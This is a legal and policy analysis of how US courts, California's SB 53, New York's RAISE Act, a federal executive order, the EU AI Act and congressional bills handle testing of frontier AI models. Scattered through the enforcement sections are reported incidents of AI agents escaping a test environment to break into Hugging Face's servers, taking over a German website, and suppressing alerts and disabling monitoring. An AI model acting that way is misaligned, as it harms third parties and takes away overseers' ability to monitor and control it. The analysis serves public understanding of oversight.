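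Lin's ruling is more useful as a guide to the record an agency needs. The right official should complete the assessment before anyone announces the result, and the assessment should explain why milder measures would not work. Testing may be one of those milder measures. Lin noted that the Pentagon already tested each Claude model before using it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss a hidden flaw. A developer that has allowed thorough testing can therefore better fight an exclusion, which is a practical reason to cooperate.

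The courts also differed on when a company must get a hearing. Lin required notice and a chance to respond before the penalty, unless the government could show a specific need for urgency. The appeals court accepted prompt notice afterward. The June export-control letter, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no explanation, would be hard to defend under Lin's approach unless officials could prove an emergency.

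An agency is safest from a retaliation claim if it applies the same demand to every developer and keeps its opinions about them out of the paperwork. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from a 2026 case in which the appeals court in California had upheld an executive order despite hostile remarks in the talking points issued with it. That order had a genuine security purpose and no hostile language in its text, whereas the measures against Anthropic were themselves hostile in their wording. A developer would have a strong claim if it publicly criticized a testing program and then received a penalty that mentioned the criticism. A developer that quietly refused the test would probably lose, at least in Washington, where the majority treated a refusal to accept the government's terms as a business decision.

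This makes Michael's October threat to use export controls against uncooperative companies easier to defend than his March memo, because in October he complained about a lack of cooperation rather than about what anyone had said. But Lin's reasoning would apply if a developer could show that "uncooperative" meant "critical". She relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms cannot involve protected speech.

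Neither court ruled on whether releasing a model is itself speech, or whether the government may require a developer to test a model that it is not selling to the government. Anthropic had never objected to the Pentagon's tests, so neither question arose.

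## State testing laws and the federal order against them

Unlike a president, a state legislature can regulate companies to protect its residents without relying on an older statute. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a safety law for frontier models. In Executive Order 14365, issued on December 11, President Trump told federal agencies to fight state AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act later that month. Illinois has since enacted a frontier-model law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

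### Whom the laws cover

The California and New York laws both define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that Biden used in 2023. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but neither law sets a penalty if they don't.

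Both laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Neither law covers a chatbot that harms its users one at a time.

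| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
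| Report of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| State power to add rules | Only to accept federal incident-reporting standards as a substitute | Rules to implement the act, including further reporting duties |

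### Where the laws require a test

Neither law explicitly requires developers to test a model before release. Under the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, and reviews the results before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The company's duty to test therefore comes from what it promises in the framework.

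A developer that commits in its framework to having outside biologists test every new model before release violates SB 53 if it skips that test, and the Attorney General can sue. A developer that writes only that its staff will "consider relevant evidence" about biological risks could release a similar model after an afternoon's discussion and probably comply.

A court would probably find that a framework without any assessment did not comply, because the statute's list of subjects refers to "the results of assessments", which makes sense only if the developer carries some out. But the legislature did not say how rigorous an assessment has to be, or that it must involve running experiments on the model. A developer that declined to use outside evaluators could probably satisfy the item about them by saying so.

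Companies can also change their promises. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently drop a test one day, release the model the next and tell the public three weeks later. The law's text does not clearly forbid this, though it would look bad and a prosecutor might argue that the published framework still bound the company.

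The duty to publish results is simpler. Before or when a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. These reporting duties are like Biden's, except that the public can read the report on each released model. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify any redactions and keep the full version for five years.

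Neither state can block a release because of a bad test result, and neither gives its officials access to the model. New York comes closest to setting a precondition for release. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement every two years. But the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

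New York's new office could make the testing duty firmer by defining "in detail". It could, for example, require each framework to name the tests a company uses and the score that would stop a release. A rule dictating which tests to run would be more vulnerable in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. A developer would make the same argument against a rule dictating tests, since legislators had considered stronger language on testing and removed it.

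Unlike CAISI, the office will also have its own source of funding, because large developers must pay its running costs in shares that the department sets.

### Enforcement so far

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is not publicly known to have collected a penalty under SB 53, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. But three episodes in 2026 show how the California law works in practice.

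In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods. This is a fairly ordinary dispute over wording, but before 2026 it would have had no legal consequences. It also shows the weakness of a law that enforces promises written by the regulated company, since vague wording in those promises helps the company in court.

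In the second, more serious episode, OpenAI announced on July 21 that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's text supports them, because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm only if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The law's supporters had feared this kind of autonomous break-in, but this one apparently injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

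A later disclosure seems closer to meeting SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether it filed a report, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state is due to begin publishing anonymized totals in 2027.

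Bonta instead sued OpenAI under older laws on November 16. He had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports claims of public nuisance and deception, neither of which depends on SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI says that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has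 since strengthened its safeguards.

A court order of that kind could affect testing far more than a $1 million penalty, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 does not prevent such an order, because its duties add to those under other laws. Eight other states took a similar approach in October, when they sued OpenAI under their laws on unfair and deceptive practices. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing. Under general laws, however, a judge decides what a company should have done only after an incident, whereas SB 53 sets a developer's obligations in advance.

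### What lawmakers removed

California nearly enacted a law in 2024 that directly required AI developers to test their models. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk remained. Pho recounts that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate, an unusual step for a state bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

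Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Wiener used the group's work for SB 53, which passed the state Senate 37 to 0. The industry kept lobbying, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions before it reached Newsom. These included an annual outside audit that an earlier draft would have started in 2030. After the Hugging Face incident, Wiener said that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

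New York gave up more of its original requirements. The State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, which legislators passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies also had to describe their testing procedures in detail. Earlier Senate wording required them to cover whether the model could evade human control and whether someone could misuse it, modify it, or use it to create another dangerous model. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

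Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after legislators agreed to change it. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced most of the text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that a few of New York's own provisions survived.

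So the most demanding parts of both laws disappeared through ordinary state politics, without any federal action. State legislators could also weaken or strengthen what is left. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. It doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which is where the law fell short in July.

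### Why the order does not displace state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes, treaties and agency regulations authorized by Congress override conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. An executive order can preempt state law only if it rests on power from Congress. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told federal officials to sue, withhold money, consider new rules and draft legislation. He did not try to cancel any state AI laws himself, and he cited no statute that lets a president do so.

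The closest precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice about Mexican citizens on death row. Texas refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that Bush's memorandum did not override Texas law because neither a treaty nor a statute gave him that power. A developer that ignored SB 53 and relied on Trump's order would lose for the same reason.

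The government has one helpful case, which also involved a California disclosure law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down, 5–4, a requirement that insurers publish information about policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The law interfered with settlements that the president had negotiated with Germany and other countries. Trump's lawyers could argue that competition with China makes AI a matter of foreign policy too. But SB 53 does not conflict with any agreement between Trump and a foreign government, and in *Medellín* the Court confined this line of cases to the settlement of claims.

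### Lawsuits, money, rules and Congress

Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. There is no public sign that it has sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A separate Justice Department task force coordinates enforcement against misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

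The department has opposed other kinds of state law. In August 2026 it filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). That choice makes some legal sense, because a company can claim that a state law violates its right to free speech, while the federal government would struggle to assert the company's right for it. The government can sue in its own name when a state law conflicts with federal law, but there is currently no federal testing rule for SB 53 to conflict with.

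The money comes mainly from a $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend broadband to places without it. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for funds left over after networks are built, as far as federal law allowed. He told other agencies to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce such laws while it received the money.

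Courts let Congress attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and are not coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law withholding a small share of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The link between rural broadband and tests for biological weapons is much less obvious than the link between highways and the drinking age. The bigger problem for the administration is that Congress, not the president, sets the conditions. In 2018 a federal appeals court in California ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized him to do so.

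A state might also find it difficult to promise not to enforce its law in exchange for federal broadband money. In both California and New York, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and voters elect that official separately from the governor. A governor therefore could not simply make that promise on the Attorney General's behalf. No state is known to have lost federal money over a law on frontier models.

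The funding threat depends on a list of onerous state laws that the Commerce Department had to publish by March 11, 2026. The department apparently missed that deadline, and no published list is known to name SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The order also gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days from the list's publication to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, so the FCC has no deadline until the list is published.

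An FCC rule would also be vulnerable in court. Congress gave the commission power over communication by wire and radio, and a developer's test results may not count as either. The FCC once gave up most of its authority over internet providers while forbidding states to regulate them. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that ban because an agency cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate. If the FCC did adopt a valid standard for incident reports, California might be able to accept it, because SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services substitute an equally strict federal standard for its own.

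Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that make models change truthful answers. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July 2026 federal proposal on this theme that singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had already repealed that law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a model to change its answers, so this argument for preemption would not apply to them.

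Congress can preempt both laws. SB 53 expressly yields to federal law, though it would have to anyway. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025, after the California Attorney General's office sent letters opposing it. A bipartisan House draft released in June 2026 would combine federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

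SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, which gives the executive branch some influence over the law's reach without new legislation. If the administration put its secret review framework into binding contracts that forbade companies to disclose test results, a developer could argue that it no longer had to publish a summary of those results. The clause would not excuse the developer from publishing the results of its own separate tests. A nonbinding memorandum like those CAISI signed in 2024 would probably not count as a contract.

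### Would the laws survive a constitutional challenge?

No court is known to have ruled on either law's validity. The largest developers have had little reason to sue, since they published safety frameworks before California required them to. A challenge would probably rest on the Commerce Clause or the First Amendment, both of which Trump's order mentions.

Courts read the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states, as implicitly limiting state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden that trade. Critics of SB 53 say that it lets one state set rules for models used nationwide. This argument became much weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.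 It rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, and most of the leading ones are headquartered in California. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A challenger could still argue that the burden clearly outweighs the local benefit, but publishing a framework and a summary of each assessment costs very little compared with training a frontier model. New York also removed most of the conflict between the two laws by copying California's text. A developer can write one detailed framework for both and report every incident within 72 hours.

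The First Amendment is a more serious threat, because both laws make companies speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court in California ruled against two other state disclosure laws. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that a framework explaining which risks it considers catastrophic and whether its safeguards are adequate is also a compelled opinion.

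California would reply that those laws were about lawful speech, whereas SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have more freedom to make companies disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own services. The summary of test results should fit that rule fairly well. The framework is more open to challenge because it involves judgment and prediction. If a court struck down only the duty to publish the framework, the rest of the law could survive, since both states made their provisions severable.

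By removing the direct testing duties, legislators made their laws easier to pass but probably harder to defend against a free speech claim, because requiring a company to publish a framework regulates its speech, while requiring it to run a test regulates its conduct. A developer could still object to a testing duty by arguing that building a model is expression, but that claim would be harder to win than one about compelled statements.

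Companies may also argue that state testing laws expose their trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The same argument would be weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both let developers redact trade secrets.

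### One national standard or several state laws

In his order, Trump argues that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow, particularly for start-ups. This argument is not very convincing for frontier testing today, because the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and the two largest state laws are nearly the same. It could become more convincing if states diverged, for example by requiring different tests for the same danger or different thresholds for release.

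The better argument for a national standard is that judging whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent or a cyberweapon may take classified knowledge, which the NSA and the national laboratories have and a state emergency office does not. A model released in one state also reaches every other state within minutes. State officials also see the appeal of national rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

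Supporters of state action point to the lack of a federal law, and don't usually claim that 50 state laws are better than one good federal law. When Newsom signed SB 53, he defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). States can also try different approaches and correct them. The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in California's definition within seven months of the law taking effect, and the legislature can close it without waiting for federal action. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

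Some of Trump's allies would let some state AI rules stand. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, wants federal lawmakers to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. But Trump did not list transparency among the topics his proposed legislation must leave to the states, and he told the Commerce Department to look specifically for laws that compel disclosure.

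A federal law that required tests and gave an agency the ability to check them would be a good reason to give up the state testing laws. But a federal ban on state laws without a federal testing requirement would leave the public with less protection than it has now, because developers could again drop a promised test without breaking any law written for frontier models.

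## The European Union's duty to evaluate models

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), directly requires developers to test their models, which neither California nor New York does. Those states instead make developers keep their own published promises about testing. The EU duty applies to any company that offers a sufficiently capable model on the EU market, even one whose staff and servers are all in California.

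### What Article 55 requires

The European Union's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate each model using standardized, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. As part of this evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI.

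A provider that has run no tests is therefore breaking the law, whereas a company that had run none might have complied with Biden's 2023 reporting duty. Article 55 sets no date for the tests, but under one of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret EU laws), providers should evaluate a model especially before first putting it on the market. No official has to approve the results before release.

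"Systemic risk" is much broader than "catastrophic risk" in the state laws. It includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can come under the duty in two ways. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a reprint of this part of the Act, lists criteria for designation such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

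A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, and the Commission decides whether the argument is good enough, according to the accounting firm EY (2025).

The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

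### The code of practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how to judge the results. To help with this, independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice in consultation with companies and researchers, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It runs evaluations, compares the results with risk levels it set in advance, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, though the company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or if the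 company cannot find qualified evaluators. The company must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of its release.

As in California, the company sets its own limits. But vague wording helps it less in Europe, because the law requires it to evaluate its models whatever its framework contains. The outside tests also depend on who counts as independent and qualified, and the European Commission has asked experts to help it develop those requirements.

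Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to evaluate any model that qualifies. It can use its own methods, but it must show the Commission that they are "alternative adequate means of compliance".

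### What the Commission can do

Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask for access to a model. OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic did not immediately give EU institutions access to Mythos. Officials planned a trip to San Francisco in May to ask for it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two sides reached an agreement in June, after months of requests. A Commission spokesperson had told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that once officials' powers began, they would make sure they got access if they needed it.

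The Commission can now demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of the provision. The Commission may request access through the interface that customers' software uses, or by other means, including source code. It must state its legal basis and reasons, whereas Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave Anthropic no reasons for his restrictions in June 2026.

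If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require a provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing a request for information or access. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

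A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The provider can also argue there that part of the Act is invalid.

### An American model in Europe

Suppose an American developer that has signed the code plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations for January 2027. The model will be too small to count as a frontier model in California or New York, but the developer must notify the Commission. In April, the developer's staff and an outside firm find that the finished model can take over a controller used in European water plants. The developer's framework treats that risk as unacceptable, so the company adds safeguards and tests again. In June, it sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model the same day.

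An official who reads the report notices that nobody tested whether the model can copy itself to other computers. A developer could probably have skipped that test under Biden's order, but in the EU the omission may breach Article 55, because loss of control is one of the risks in the code. The official would probably raise the matter informally first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as officials' preferred first step.

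If that fails, the Commission can demand access and have experts run the missing test. If the result is bad, the Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from Europe. Even if the model is harmless, the Commission could fine the developer for failing to evaluate it properly. None of this would stop the developer from selling the model in the United States, and a developer that never offers its model in Europe can avoid the duty.

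### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. MLex reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, and describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

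Officials then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In September a Commission spokesperson warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

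Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson responded that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. There is no sign that it has yet fined a provider or compelled access to a model.

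The duty to report incidents has already produced a report. After OpenAI agents took over a German website, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that officials had received it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*. California officials had concluded that state law did not require OpenAI to report its agent's break-in at Hugging Face.

The AI Office's ability to do more depends partly on the size of its staff. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team, and that the Commission wanted 38 more. The nonprofit Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

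### Tests that go wrong before release

The outcome of the investigations may depend on an exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for those purposes. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Commission can penalize OpenAI or Anthropic for accidents during internal tests.

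The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale. The word "development" would mean very little if everything before release were exempt. The research exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape.

The argument should work well for a model that a company already sells, or an unreleased version close to it. It is much weaker for a model the company never intends to sell. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) similarly concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

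According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model in an internal process counts as putting it on the market if the process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could probably argue that it has not put the model on the market.

### What it takes to change the Act

No single official can revoke Article 55. The Commission must propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve it. The Council normally needs votes from 55 percent of member countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

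The European Union has already amended the Act once. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the rules. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of July 8, postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

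The omnibus did not postpone the duty to evaluate models or the Commission's power to enforce it. It removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect. A company that follows the code therefore still gets no legal presumption that it complies with Article 55. A future European technical standard could provide one.

The Commission could also weaken the duty by not enforcing it, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule. No national regulator could enforce it instead, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

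The threat of US retaliation gives the European Commission a reason to hesitate over enforcing the AI Act. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different digital law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Trump lost his emergency tariff power in February, but other trade laws still let him impose tariffs over foreign practices he considers unfair. The Commission still began enforcing the AI Act weeks after his warning.

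US export controls could also conflict with the Act. If Lutnick had restricted Mythos in September rather than June, Anthropic could have needed an American license to show it to European officials while facing a European fine for refusing. The Commission might have excused Anthropic, but the Act gives no automatic exemption for conflicting foreign law.

### Can a fixed statute keep up?

Critics argue that detailed technology laws soon become outdated. Since EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, developers have found ways to get more out of smaller models, so the computing power used in training has become a less reliable sign of danger. The Act also treats a model's arrival on the market as the decisive moment, but the agents that alarmed regulators in 2026 escaped during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt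 whether the Commission's powers are broad enough as such agents improve.

Defenders of the Act can reply that its most technical parts are open to revision. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, usually within three months. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission can already designate a dangerous model below it. Article 55 requires testing to reflect the "state of the art", so a test that satisfied it in 2025 may no longer be good enough in 2027. Companies and officials can revise the code without a vote in Parliament. The Commission also convened its scientific panel in October 2026 for a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI systems.

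This reply is convincing for thresholds and test methods, but not for the research exemption, which only Parliament and the Council can narrow. The omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, even with a deadline approaching, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

The Commission could also use this flexibility to weaken the Act. If it raised the threshold or accepted a less demanding code, fewer models would face serious tests, even though the wording of Article 55 had not changed.

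## Bills in Congress for binding federal testing

Only Congress could impose a nationwide duty like Article 55 in the United States. It could require developers to test their models and set the penalty for refusing. It could also fund government testers, give them an office that no president could abolish by executive order, and choose which court hears challenges. None of the main bills introduced since 2025 would do all of this, and only one would make government testing compulsory.

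Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill on safety frameworks and outside assessment, and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, also a House bill, followed on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A fourth bill, the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give CAISI a statutory basis.

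| | Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department | Developer, under its own framework and federal minimum rules | No testing duty | CAISI, voluntarily |
| Who judges the result | Energy Department, with no pass mark | Developer; licensed outside verifiers also assess the largest companies | Nobody | CAISI, without power to act on it |
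| Can officials block a release? | Only if the developer does not take part | Only by emergency order | No, but they can order a shutdown after an incident | No |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day or prison for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order | None |
| Expiry | Seven years after enactment | None | None | Five years after enactment |
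| Last known stage | Senate committee, September 2025 | House committees, July 2026 | Introduced, July 2026 | Approved by House committee, June 2026 |

### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a program of classified tests. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or took steps to start such a training run, would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. Testers would look for loss of control, deception and risks to critical infrastructure, among other things. They would also estimate the likelihood of "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labor markets, though such effects are hard to measure in a laboratory.

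The developer would receive a formal report on the risks, but the bill sets no score that a model must reach. It bars developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the testing and supply what the department asks for. A developer that did both could release a model even if it performed terribly, and apparently even before the tests were finished, since the bill does not require it to wait.

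A developer that refused to take part would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million a year, and the bill sets no maximum. The bill has no special rules for court review, so a developer would probably have to challenge a particular demand under the Administrative Procedure Act.

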